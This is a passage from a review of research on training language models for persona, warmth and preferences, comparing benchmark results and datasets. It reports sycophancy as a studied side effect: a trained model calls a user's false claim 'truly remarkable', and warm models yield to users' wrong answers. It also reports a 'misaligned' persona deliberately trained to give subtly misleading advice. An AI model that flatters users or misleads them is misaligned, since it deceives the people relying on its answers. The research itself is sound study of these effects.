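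Dhoot and colleagues had more success with new formats, though they trained an attitude to risk rather than a tone. Instead of using DPO, they had the student write an answer, then trained it towards the probabilities that a frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its prompt, assigned to each token. This way, the student can't pick up another model's style by accident. They then tested the student on decisions in unfamiliar forms, such as choices made through a software tool or with words in place of numerical probabilities. The best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on examples or preference pairs in the original format. On the two Gemma models, however, the direct methods did as well or better.

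### The capability benchmarks

Maiya and colleagues ran five multiple-choice benchmarks on three of the 11 personas. Besides TruthfulQA and MMLU, they used WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and ARC Challenge (school science questions).

| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC | MMLU |
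|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 45.9 | 72.6 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| Llama, flourishing | 42.9 | 71.5 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 64.1 |
| Llama, loving | 45.4 | 71.6 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama, misaligned | 34.1 | 68.8 | 56.7 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen, original | 54.7 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| Qwen, flourishing | 47.9 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 74.2 |
| Qwen, loving | 47.4 | 70.0 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
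| Qwen, misaligned | 35.6 | 67.2 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 73.5 |
| Gemma, original | 43.9 | 61.2 | 50.1 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| Gemma, flourishing | 44.5 | 62.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 59.5 |
| Gemma, loving | 46.6 | 64.6 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma, misaligned | 35.8 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 49.3 | 56.8 |

The standard errors are more than three points for MMLU, half a point for HellaSwag and between one and one and a half points for the rest.

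According to the paper, only the misaligned persona caused notable losses, of up to 19 points on TruthfulQA and 17 on ARC. These losses may be intended, since that persona's constitution calls for misleading advice and many of the teacher's answers were subtly wrong as a result. The losses also show that pairs written to teach a character can change a model's answers to factual questions.

The claim is too favorable to the other two personas. Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by 6.8 points with the flourishing persona and 7.3 with the loving one, about four times the standard error of the difference. The flourishing constitution explicitly values being direct and honest, but this didn't prevent the drop. Ye and colleagues also saw TruthfulQA scores fall when they used DPO for emotional support. Llama's scores fell on all five tests with both personas, by between 0.5 and 3.3 points. Most of these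 losses could individually be noise, but the fact that all ten scores fell suggests a real effect.

Averaging the tests would hide Qwen's loss. Its average rose by 1.5 points with the flourishing persona and 1.0 with the loving one, because its WinoGrande score rose by more than ten points. That score also rose by almost eight points with the misaligned persona. It seems unlikely that three such different personas all made Qwen better at understanding pronouns. Fine-tuning may instead have changed how the model handles the test's format, in which case some of the losses could be artefacts too.

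These benchmarks also never have the model write an answer in character, because they only compare the probabilities it gives to the listed options. They therefore miss the most obvious way a persona could do damage. A remorseful model, for example, could score well and still apologise to users instead of answering them. Maiya and colleagues didn't benchmark that persona, or the sycophantic and impulsive ones, and they didn't test mathematics or programming. They describe the evaluation as initial and suggest that the small changes may be partly due to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen.

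Baines and colleagues added GSM8K to MMLU and TruthfulQA in their tests of Llama 3.1 8B, and report little or no loss for single traits at normal strength. A trait's strength can be changed after training by scaling its LoRA weights. MMLU scores tended to fall when they combined five traits at high strength, though larger models seemed to tolerate this much better.

### Side effects on values and honesty

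A user told the sycophantic Llama that all music since the 20th century is "objectively bad" and asked for help with an essay about it. The model called the user's view "truly remarkable" and offered no counterarguments. The original model had offered some, including that taste in music is subjective. This persona was meant to flatter, but milder personas can have unintended effects on values and honesty that knowledge benchmarks don't measure.

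*Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous manuscript under review for a machine-learning conference, scores the 11 released Qwen personas against all 11 constitutions. It uses the *EigenBench* method on moral dilemmas, with three leading commercial models added to the group. Training raised the score on the intended persona by 156 Elo points on average. But training any persona other than the flourishing one, including the loving one, lowered the score on the flourishing constitution. Checkpoints from the loving model's training show this drop during DPO, so the second stage can't be the only cause.

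The sarcastic model scored higher on the misaligned constitution than the misaligned model did, with a gain of 140 points against 115. Putting the sarcastic constitution in a prompt did not have this effect. The misaligned constitution also describes cynicism and a lack of empathy, which a sarcastic reply to a moral dilemma could easily match, so the result doesn't prove that the sarcastic model gives dangerous advice. Still, it suggests that a developer who wants only a sharper sense of humour should test for other changes too. Dhoot and colleagues also found an unplanned change in all four of their models, which became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

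Experiments on models trained to be warm show the need for a separate test of whether a model keeps to a correct answer when a user objects. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared 275 prompted personas and found that the more agreeable ones were more sycophantic, although models were generally less sycophantic with a persona than without one.

Baines and colleagues measured how often Llama models with trained personas apologised after a user wrongly told them that they had made a mistake. Training for agreeableness changed the rate, but the rate changed almost as much in a control model whose constitution told it not to vary on any of the five traits. The cause could be the wording of that constitution or something else in the training process. Without the control, they would probably have attributed the whole change to agreeableness. Maiya and colleagues had no such control, so the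 drop in Qwen's TruthfulQA score may have little to do with training it to be loving or candid.

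## Warmth and accuracy: two experiments that disagree

Two research groups disagree about whether training a model to be warm makes it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that warm models made more errors, especially when users were sad or mistaken. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues replied in October 2026, in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, that training on the same kind of conversations harms accuracy about as much even when the tone is unchanged.

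Both main experiments use SFT, so their results apply to preference training only by analogy. The analogy partly holds because both methods make warm replies more probable. But SFT uses no rejected answers or reference model, so preference training could have larger or smaller side effects.

### 1,617 conversations, rewritten

Ibrahim and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, sampled 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The sample was spread evenly over six kinds of request, such as factual questions and advice. They instructed GPT-4o to make the 3,667 replies warmer without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. The main findings come from models trained for two passes over the data.

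The models answered 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA and MedQA (medical exams), and 125 prompts from MASK that ask for disinformation, where a refusal counted as correct. GPT-4o marked the free-text answers. Warm models had higher error rates on every test, by 8.6 points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on MASK and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that controls for model and task. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is well above these averages, so it presumably describes particular models and conditions.

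Adding a sentence that expressed emotion to the question sometimes changed the gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.2 points. Anger and happiness did not change it significantly.

In another version, the user suggests a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it is probably London. The warm models' error rate was then about 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was already about 7 points without the suggestion, so extra sycophancy accounts for roughly 4 of the 11.

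MMLU and GSM8K scores barely changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who ran only these tests would have missed the problem in four of the five models. This is a reason for caution about the personas that Maiya and colleagues trained, even though those personas lost little on most benchmarks.

To check whether any fine-tuning would have this effect, the researchers also trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on a cold version of the conversations, with direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. They were lower than the warm models' in every condition, and significantly so in 79% of them.

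The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), included this control for only two models, but concluded more firmly that warmth itself accounts for the losses. The version published in *Nature* concludes that changes related to warmth "probably" cause the losses, and that other ways of making a model warm might not have the same effect.

The cold control is imperfect because it also changes the tone. Suppose that training on these conversations lowers a model's accuracy by five points whatever the tone, and that learning to be direct raises it by five. The cold model would then show no loss, and the warm model's whole loss would seem to come from warmth. The GPT-4o comparison is also uneven, because the researchers had to train the cold version at a lower learning rate to keep it stable.

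### The same kind of conversations, with the tone left alone

Shi and colleagues used a neutral control instead. They prepared 15,870 ShareGPT conversations in three versions. The "no-tone" version keeps ChatGPT's original replies, the warm version follows the Oxford group's rewriting instructions, and the adaptive version varies the tone with the topic. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters each: Llama 3.1, Qwen3, and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Qwen3. The table shows how many points each score changed after training on the no-tone and warm versions.

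| Test | Llama: no-tone / warm | Qwen3: no-tone / warm | DeepSeek: no-tone / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −14 / +2 | +1 / −3 | −27 / −23 |
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| MASK (honesty) | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |

Llama's contrast on GSM8K is the most striking, but it is weak evidence about mathematics. Llama started at 39%, while Ye and colleagues measured 79% for an older Llama of the same size. The prompts in this experiment instructed the model to be concise and return only a number, which may have made it less likely to work through the problem. When Shi and colleagues gave the untrained Llama a long prompt asking for warmth, its score rose to 65%. So the GSM8K scores here probably depend heavily on whether the model writes out its working.

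TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA are more useful for comparison because both groups used them to test knowledge. Averaged over the three tests and three models, warm training lowered accuracy by 5.9 points, close to the Oxford group's 7.3 points on the same tests. But no-tone training lowered it by 6.3 points. The Oxford result therefore roughly replicates, but the explanation that warmth causes the drop does not, at least for these small models. Warm training did slightly more damage than no-tone training to Llama and Qwen3, and clearly less to DeepSeek. The paper gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise.

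According to the abstract, the root cause is "distribution shift" (the training conversations are unlike the test questions), not warmth. The body of the paper gives a more cautious explanation, that both the conversations and the tone caused the damage.

The no-tone control isn't perfect either. Its replies come straight from an early ChatGPT, while a language model rewrote the warm ones and may have improved them. If so, the no-tone models did badly partly because they learned from worse answers. Training on replies that the same model rewrote without changing their tone would test this.

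### Where the controls conflict

No model went through both controls. The Oxford group ran theirs on models with at least 32 billion parameters, and Shi and colleagues ran theirs on models with about 8 billion. Small models may be more fragile, as the drop in Llama 8B's MMLU score suggests.

Shi and colleagues also used twice the learning rate and, if each conversation counts as one example, about 500 updates (15,870 / 32), compared with about 200 (1,617 × 2 / 16) for the Oxford group's open models. This heavier training could have caused more damage unrelated to tone. The DeepSeek model's large losses in mathematics may also be partly because it had learned to reason at length before answering, while ordinary ChatGPT replies contain no such reasoning.

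The tests differ too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and scored TriviaQA by exact match, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. More importantly, they did not test how a warm model responds when a user says something false. Their sycophancy test covers philosophy, politics and language research, where the user has an opinion rather than a plainly wrong answer. Before warmth training, the models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time, so sycophancy had little room to increase.

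The no-tone control undermines the inference that warmth must be to blame when a small model becomes less accurate after warm training. It doesn't refute the findings for larger models, which cold rewrites barely harmed, or the finding about false beliefs. Shi and colleagues don't discuss the cold control. They also say that the Oxford group evaluated warmth on only four benchmarks, but the group also used MMLU, GSM8K and the test of harmful requests. Training one large model on neutral, warm and cold versions of the same conversations, then testing all three with users who state false beliefs, would do much to settle the dispute.

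Prompting offers a partial answer because it changes the tone without training data. The Oxford group found that prompts asking for warmth also reduced accuracy, though less than training did and less consistently. Accuracy fell most when users stated false beliefs, by 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B.

Some of Shi and colleagues' own prompting results fit poorly with their paper's title. With the Oxford group's warmth prompt, GPT-4o-mini fell from 73% to 62% on TriviaQA, and Llama 8B fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA. Distribution shift in training can't explain these losses, because the models were only prompted. But the same prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's honesty score on MASK from 12% to 44%. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* also found that the effect depends on the model, with agreeable personas more sycophantic in nine of 13 models.

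### Matching the tone to the task

A developer may not need to choose one tone for everything. In the adaptive version of the data, replies are direct for facts, mathematics and code, firm when the user is wrong, professional for refusals and medical or legal matters, and warm for personal problems.

On the ShareGPT conversations, this worked well for honesty but badly for empathy. The adaptive models scored 68% to 72% on MASK, compared with 42% to 65% for the warm models. On CounselBench's counselling questions, where the adaptive models were meant to be warm, they scored 3.2 to 3.4 out of 5 for empathy, slightly lower than the untrained models. The warm models scored 4.0 to 4.5.

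Shi and colleagues then built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resemble the test questions, including 900 problems from GSM8K's training set, 500 medical exam questions and 800 mental health questions. GPT-4o answered each one twice, once warmly and once in the tone assigned to its source. Most of the earlier damage disappeared. With warm answers, Llama lost 1 point on GSM8K and nothing on TruthfulQA, and DeepSeek lost nothing on either.

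They credit the match between training and test questions. That is plausible, but the models also received only about 150 updates instead of 500, and some of the data was effectively practice for the tests. This experiment has no neutral version, so it can't separate the effect of warm answers from the effect of training on the new questions.

It does, however, compare warm and adaptive answers to the same questions.

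| MASK honesty | Before training | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3 | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek | 68 | 55 | 62 |

Warm answers lowered honesty in all three models, even though the mismatch that is supposed to explain the damage was now much smaller. MASK has only 125 prompts, so a difference of a few points means little, but Llama's 23-point drop is hard to dismiss. This result supports the Oxford group's worry more than the paper acknowledges. But warm answers did at least as well as adaptive ones on TruthfulQA and MedQA for every model, so uniform warmth doesn't seem to harm everything that depends on accuracy.

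The adaptive data included examples in which the model firmly corrects the user. Training on this data raised the share of Llama's answers that did not follow the user's opinion from 3.7% to 9.6%, but Llama still followed the user's opinion in about 90% of its answers.

Much newer models have trouble with this balance too. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where the model should be honest or acknowledge the user's feelings. The models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven then failed more often to acknowledge feelings appropriately.

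### Factual questions from emotional users

Most benchmarks test accuracy and empathy separately, but a user may be upset and also need a correct answer. Shi and colleagues built EmoFact to test both at once. They took 1,664 questions from ten of their tests and made eight versions of each by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after the question. In one example, a problem about typing speed ends with the user saying they are drowning in despair.

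They gave these questions to Llama and DeepSeek, both untrained and after training on the 4,803 examples. Honesty on MASK rose in all six cases, by 5 to 24 points, but accuracy on a test of medical reasoning fell in five of the six. Accuracy fell most for the untrained Llama, which sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering the medical question. It scored 43% without the emotional sentence, 42% when the sentence came first and 17% when it came last, so a test that always put the sentence first would have shown almost none of this drop.

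The Oxford group had found that sadness lowers the accuracy of warm models more than that of their originals. EmoFact shows no clear sign of this for emotion in general. On TriviaQA, for instance, emotional sentences lowered the warm Llama's score by 5 points and the untrained one's by 4, while for DeepSeek the drops were 1 and 4. But these warm models had been trained on similar questions. EmoFact also doesn't combine emotion with a false factual belief, the condition in which the Oxford group's warm models did worst, with an error rate 12.1 points higher than that of the originals.

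### A warmth metric that favours short replies

Any claim about the cost of warmth depends on showing that the models became warmer. The Oxford group used SocioT Warmth, a metric from Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, estimates how probable a text is after two kinds of opening, and the score is the difference. With one pair of openings, it would be

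warmth = log p(text after "My friend said") − log p(text after "The stranger said")

The full metric also uses a lover, a mentor and an idol on the warm side, and an enemy, an examiner and a dictator on the cold side.

Shi and colleagues asked people to rate replies for empathy from 1 to 5. They then checked how often each automatic measure ranked two replies to the same question in the same order as people did. SocioT Warmth matched the human order on 31% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o matched it on 78% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 80%.

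The 31% is the average of two different results. When an empathetic reply was paired with an unempathetic one of similar length, the metric matched human judgments 51% of the time, which is poor, though the best measure reached only 61%. When the empathetic reply was paired with a short neutral one, agreement was 12%. The metric seems to favour short texts. In a small demonstration, "OK." scored 0.153, while a long expression of sympathy scored 0.091. The metric was also designed to measure warmth, but the human raters were judging empathy.

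The bias matters here because the Oxford group's warm models wrote shorter replies than the originals, averaging 734 characters against 877. Some of the measured rise in warmth may therefore come from length, but probably not all of it, because human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer, according to the *Nature* version. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, SocioT Warmth and nearly all the other measures ranked the warm models above the untrained ones. Length doesn't explain the errors, because the Oxford group still found a gap of 7.0 points after adjusting for it.

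Shi and colleagues trained four empathy evaluators on about 45,000 texts with empathy ratings. The best evaluator agreed with people on 78% of pairs, no better than the general-purpose judges. The trained evaluators' main advantage is that they are small and cheap to run.

### Evidence from optimisation itself

Shi and colleagues also ran one experiment with reinforcement learning, using a reward for empathy. Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight replies to each emotional message, and another language model rated each reply on whether it understood the user's feelings, expressed that understanding well and met the user's unspoken need. The main reward was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which a single low rating reduces more than it would an ordinary mean. Ratings of 1, 1 and 0.25, for example, have an ordinary mean of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.5. A smaller part of the reward covered general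 quality, including accuracy, but nobody checked the replies against correct answers.

Empathy on CounselBench rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA did not change, but TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29% and honesty on MASK fell from 26% to 20%. The drop on MASK amounts to about eight prompts. The drop on TriviaQA is more likely to be real, but this was a single run on one model, without a control that rewarded something other than empathy, so it is open to the objection that Shi and colleagues raise against the Oxford group. The experiment was described as preliminary, and DPO was listed among the methods still to test.

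A student project at Stanford did use DPO. In *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a short 2025 course report, Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a very small model, on UltraFeedback and on three restyled versions of it. For the restyled versions, Gemma 3 12B wrote new chosen answers in a sycophantic, authoritative or persuasive tone, and the rejected answers were unchanged. The two answers in a pair therefore differed in source as well as tone.

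According to the report's summary, accuracy fell from 0.78 after SFT to 0.30 with the authoritative data. These figures measure how often each model beat the other five in the project, not its share of correct answers, so a tiny difference in score can change them a lot. The last column below gives the plain average of the five underlying test scores, which include MMLU and HellaSwag.

| Model | Reported "accuracy" | Average test score |
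|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.28 | 48.6 |
| After SFT | 0.78 | 51.4 |
| DPO, original UltraFeedback | 0.56 | 49.4 |
| DPO, sycophantic | 0.40 | 49.0 |
| DPO, authoritative | 0.30 | 48.8 |
| DPO, persuasive | 0.68 | 51.2 |

The apparent collapse is a loss of less than three points. Training on the original UltraFeedback also caused a two-point loss, so the new tone can explain little of the drop. The comparison is rough, because the restyled runs were much shorter and used a far lower β (0.0075 instead of 0.1).

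The replies changed far more than the scores. Asked how to apply a function to every item in a Python list, the sycophantic model gave the right tool, map(), but surrounded it with praise. It also told the user "You're absolutely right", although the user had only asked a question. A reward model compared 50 of the sycophantic model's replies with the untrained model's and preferred the sycophantic model's only 26% of the time. The figure for the SFT model was 82%.

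Cheng and colleagues ran a DPO experiment with a better control. They trained one model on preference pairs in which the chosen answer sounded less human, and a control model in the same way on pairs selected without regard to tone. The first model sounded less human than both the original and the control. It also did better on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can identify the better of two answers. This shows that DPO can change tone without an obvious general loss of performance, but the change made the tone less human-like, and RewardBench does not test how a model answers a mistaken user.

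Other work on emotion and personality has mixed results. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts, SFT, DPO and activation steering as ways of making a model express an emotion, and found that even joy could make models worse at resisting false premises. DPO was one of the weaker methods, producing the intended emotion in 58% of Llama 8B's open-ended answers, compared with 87% for the best prompt. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) used SFT and DPO to train models to have high or low levels of five personality traits. The more agreeable models generally did better on reasoning tests than the less agreeable ones, though an agreeable model may still give in to a user who is wrong.

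*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the analogy between SFT and preference training. Yang and colleagues tested a common assumption among researchers, that sycophancy comes mainly from preference training, on three open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3). They measured whether a model abandons a correct answer when challenged, whether it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it flatters people who ask for advice.

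After SFT, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. The preference stage increased it in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3, which became more sycophantic on every measure, so the effect probably depends on the preference data. None of the three developers was trying to make a model warmer, so a dataset whose chosen answers are consistently warmer than its rejected ones could have a larger effect.

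## Five preference datasets tested on fourteen benchmarks

The two groups in the dispute over warmth trained different models on different amounts of data, which made their results hard to compare. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem in *When Data Is the Algorithm* by training the same models on each of five public preference datasets, with the same settings and the same 14 benchmarks each time. None of the datasets is meant to teach a particular tone. Four are meant to make a model more helpful in general, and the fifth contains only code.

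The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both after SFT on the same instruction data. All 14 benchmarks have right answers. Five are new to this report: MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), BBH and MuSR (reasoning in several steps), and HumanEval+ (HumanEval with more tests for each program).

### Who wrote the answers and who picked the winner

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of the answers | Source of the label |
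|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | about 60,000 | 17 language models | grades from GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | about 10,700 | mostly language models | human ratings |
| Tulu 3 mixture | 272,898 | many open and commercial models | varies by source |
| ORPO mixture | 44,218 | several existing datasets | varies by source |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 | working code and a copy with bugs | fixed in advance |

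GPT-4 graded the answers in UltraFeedback on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It often gave both answers in a pair the same grade, which made the choice of winner arbitrary.

HelpSteer2 has human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Djuhera and colleagues turned these into pairs by comparing mean scores, apparently over all five qualities. This is questionable because it counts verbosity as a merit. Suppose one answer gets 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, in the order above, and a wordier one gets 3, 3, 4, 2 and 3. The wordier answer wins by 3.0 to 2.8, although it is less helpful and less correct.

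The Tulu mixture combines more than seven sources, including UltraFeedback, so the two datasets overlap. Its developers built it to train Llama 3.1, which may give it an advantage on that model. The ORPO mixture takes its name from the ORPO training method but also works with DPO. It includes only pairs whose chosen answer had a high score.

In Code-Preference-Pairs, the chosen program works and has comments that explain it, while the rejected one contains deliberate bugs with no comments pointing them out. In some pairs, the two programs do the same thing and only the comments differ. A model could therefore lower its loss by writing better code or by writing more comments.

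### The same answers with different labels

In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) classify preference datasets by whether both answers come from the same source and whether a judge or a fixed rule picks the winner of each pair. UltraFeedback's answers come from different sources, and a judge picks each winner. A fixed rule picks the winner in the code pairs and in the persona pairs where the teacher's answer always wins.

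Huang and Goyal compared the types by generating new answers to UltraFeedback's prompts and training small models with DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Training pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Both answers from the model in training, judged | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Both from Gemma 2 9B, judged | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral 7B, judged | 14.1 | 20.0 |
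| The same Gemma and Mistral answers, Gemma always chosen | 13.3 | 10.3 |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ. The judge, a reward model, scored Gemma's answer higher about 70% of the time. Always choosing the answer from Gemma, the stronger model, reversed roughly 30% of the labels and lowered Llama 3.2's score by almost ten points. Across four chat measures and the two models in the table, six of the eight scores fell below those of the untrained model. Gemma's answers also contained more emoji, and the trained models copied such habits.

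Huang and Goyal explain the results by the share of the differences in a pair that are worth learning. They measure it as

DCRM = ( σ(reward margin) − 0.5 ) / ( edit distance + probability gap + 1 )

The reward margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. The edit distance is the number of token changes needed to turn one answer into the other, and the probability gap is the difference between their log-probabilities under the starting model. With a margin of 1, the numerator is 0.23. If the edit distance is 40 and the probability gap is 9, DCRM is 0.0046. If the distance is 400 and the gap is 99, DCRM falls to a tenth of that, because the same improvement comes with far more irrelevant change.

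A dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval. The distances alone had correlations of −0.51 and −0.55, so the combined measure adds only a little. These results come from chat benchmarks with an LLM judge, so they don't show that training on pairs with a high DCRM preserves a model's mathematical ability or knowledge.

Delta learning is the idea that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is very good. This is why the preference data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 pair answers from a large model with answers from a small one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs whose chosen answers came from a 3-billion-parameter model and whose rejected answers came from a model half that size. The trained model roughly matched Tulu 3 on 11 benchmarks, although Tulu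 3 had learned from much stronger models. SFT on weak answers can make a model worse, so the benefit came from the contrast between the answers.

This seems to conflict with the failure of the "Gemma always wins" rule, since Geng and colleagues also always chose the larger model's answer. The most likely explanation is that their two models came from one family and had similar writing styles, so their answers differed mainly in quality, whereas Gemma's and Mistral's also differ in style. The two experiments also used different benchmarks, and nobody seems to have tested both kinds of pair under the same conditions.

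### An audit of the labels

Djuhera and colleagues checked every pair with FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. In the four general datasets, it gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher for the code pairs, probably because a bug is easier to recognise than a slightly better explanation.

They conclude that the chosen answer is often not the better one. Disagreement between the labels and the reward model can't establish how often, because the reward model makes mistakes too. If each were right 85% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be right on about 72% of pairs and both wrong on about 2%. They would then disagree on about a quarter of pairs, although only 15% of the labels were wrong. Agreement between UltraFeedback's labels and human preferences was similarly limited, at only 59% to 68%.

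FsfairX is also less independent than the paper suggests, because its training data included UltraFeedback, which is part of the Tulu mixture. This overlap probably raised its agreement with the labels, so agreement might be lower for a reward model trained on separate data.

When Djuhera and colleagues removed the disputed pairs and trained again, the average benchmark score rose for all five datasets on both models, by between 0.5 and 1.5 points. This is better evidence because the benchmarks have answer keys, so the gain doesn't depend on how FsfairX scores the results. Keeping only the pairs with large score differences was less successful. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, it lowered the average by about a point on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen, while removing only the disputed pairs raised it slightly. Pairs of nearly equal quality may therefore be worth keeping as long as the label marks the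 better response.

The audit also used Llama 3.3 70B to sort the prompts by subject. Between 38% and 51% of the prompts in the general datasets are requests for information. Mathematics makes up 29% of the ORPO mixture and 17% of Tulu, but less than 4% of UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each account for between 1% and 6%. HelpSteer2 has the largest share of role play, but that is only about 545 pairs. A developer who wants to improve a model's conversational manner will find little in these datasets that deals with it directly.

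### How much noise training can survive

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation of why these datasets work even if up to a fifth of the labels are wrong. Im and Li assume that each label is flipped at random with some fixed probability, and ask how often the trained model will rank a new pair wrongly.

Their analysis treats prompts as points in the model's internal space. The points form two clusters, one for prompts where answer A is right and one for prompts where answer B is. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error stays close to zero as long as

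flip rate ≤ ½ − C × √( log N / N )

where N is the number of pairs and C is larger for looser clusters. At a flip rate of one half, the labels contain no information and the model can only guess. Below that, correct labels outnumber wrong ones, and with enough data the wrong ones cancel out. If we ignore the logarithm, the number of pairs needed grows with 1 / (½ − flip rate)². A flip rate of 25% then requires four times as many pairs as perfect labels, and a flip rate of 40% requires 25 times as many.

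So random mistakes at the level the audit suggests should be tolerable in a large dataset with clear differences. But the theory is much simpler than real training because it assumes that each answer is a single token and that the flips have no pattern, while real errors often do. If annotators or judges favour longer answers, more data will reinforce that bias instead of cancelling it. The experiment with Gemma and Mistral is consistent with this concern, since its reversed labels all favoured the same model.

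The labels can also conflict with the probabilities that the model in training assigns to the answers. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, measured how probable UltraFeedback's answers were under several versions of Llama 3 8B. Even a version that had already gone through preference training assigned a higher probability to the rejected answer in about 45% of pairs. Chosen answers are often long, and a long answer is less probable than a short one simply because it has more tokens, so this figure doesn't mean that 45% of the labels are wrong.

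A reference model that favors the rejected answer affects what DPO learns. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the chosen answer is 3 lower than for the rejected one, and training reduces that deficit to 1. The trained model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. But DPO measures progress relative to the reference, so with a β of 1 the margin is already 2, and the pair's weight in further training has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction". They set the reference model's log-probability difference to zero on such pairs, which improved results on chat benchmarks.

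### What carried over to other tasks

The tables show part of the results from Djuhera and colleagues, with the average over all 14 benchmarks in the last row. "Start" is the model after SFT and before DPO.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Start | Tulu | ORPO mixture | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 | Code pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.3 | 63.5 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.8 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 47.4 | 56.2 |
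| ARC Challenge | 55.0 | 57.9 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 54.5 | 45.1 |
| HellaSwag | 60.4 | 64.9 | 60.1 | 62.3 | 61.2 | 53.4 |
| IFEval | 72.5 | 80.4 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 73.9 | 69.9 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 79.5 | 82.0 | 78.5 | 76.9 | 76.4 |
| MATH | 12.1 | 22.7 | 20.4 | 18.8 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| HumanEval | 57.9 | 67.2 | 64.6 | 61.6 | 59.2 | 70.7 |
| Average of 14 | 50.1 | 54.0 | 52.1 | 51.4 | 50.4 | 50.2 |

| Qwen 2.5 7B | Start | Tulu | ORPO mixture | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 | Code pairs |
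|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.4 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 72.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.6 | 54.5 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| ARC Challenge | 59.2 | 60.3 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| HellaSwag | 60.9 | 62.7 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 61.1 | 61.2 |
| IFEval | 68.1 | 78.0 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 70.2 | 71.1 |
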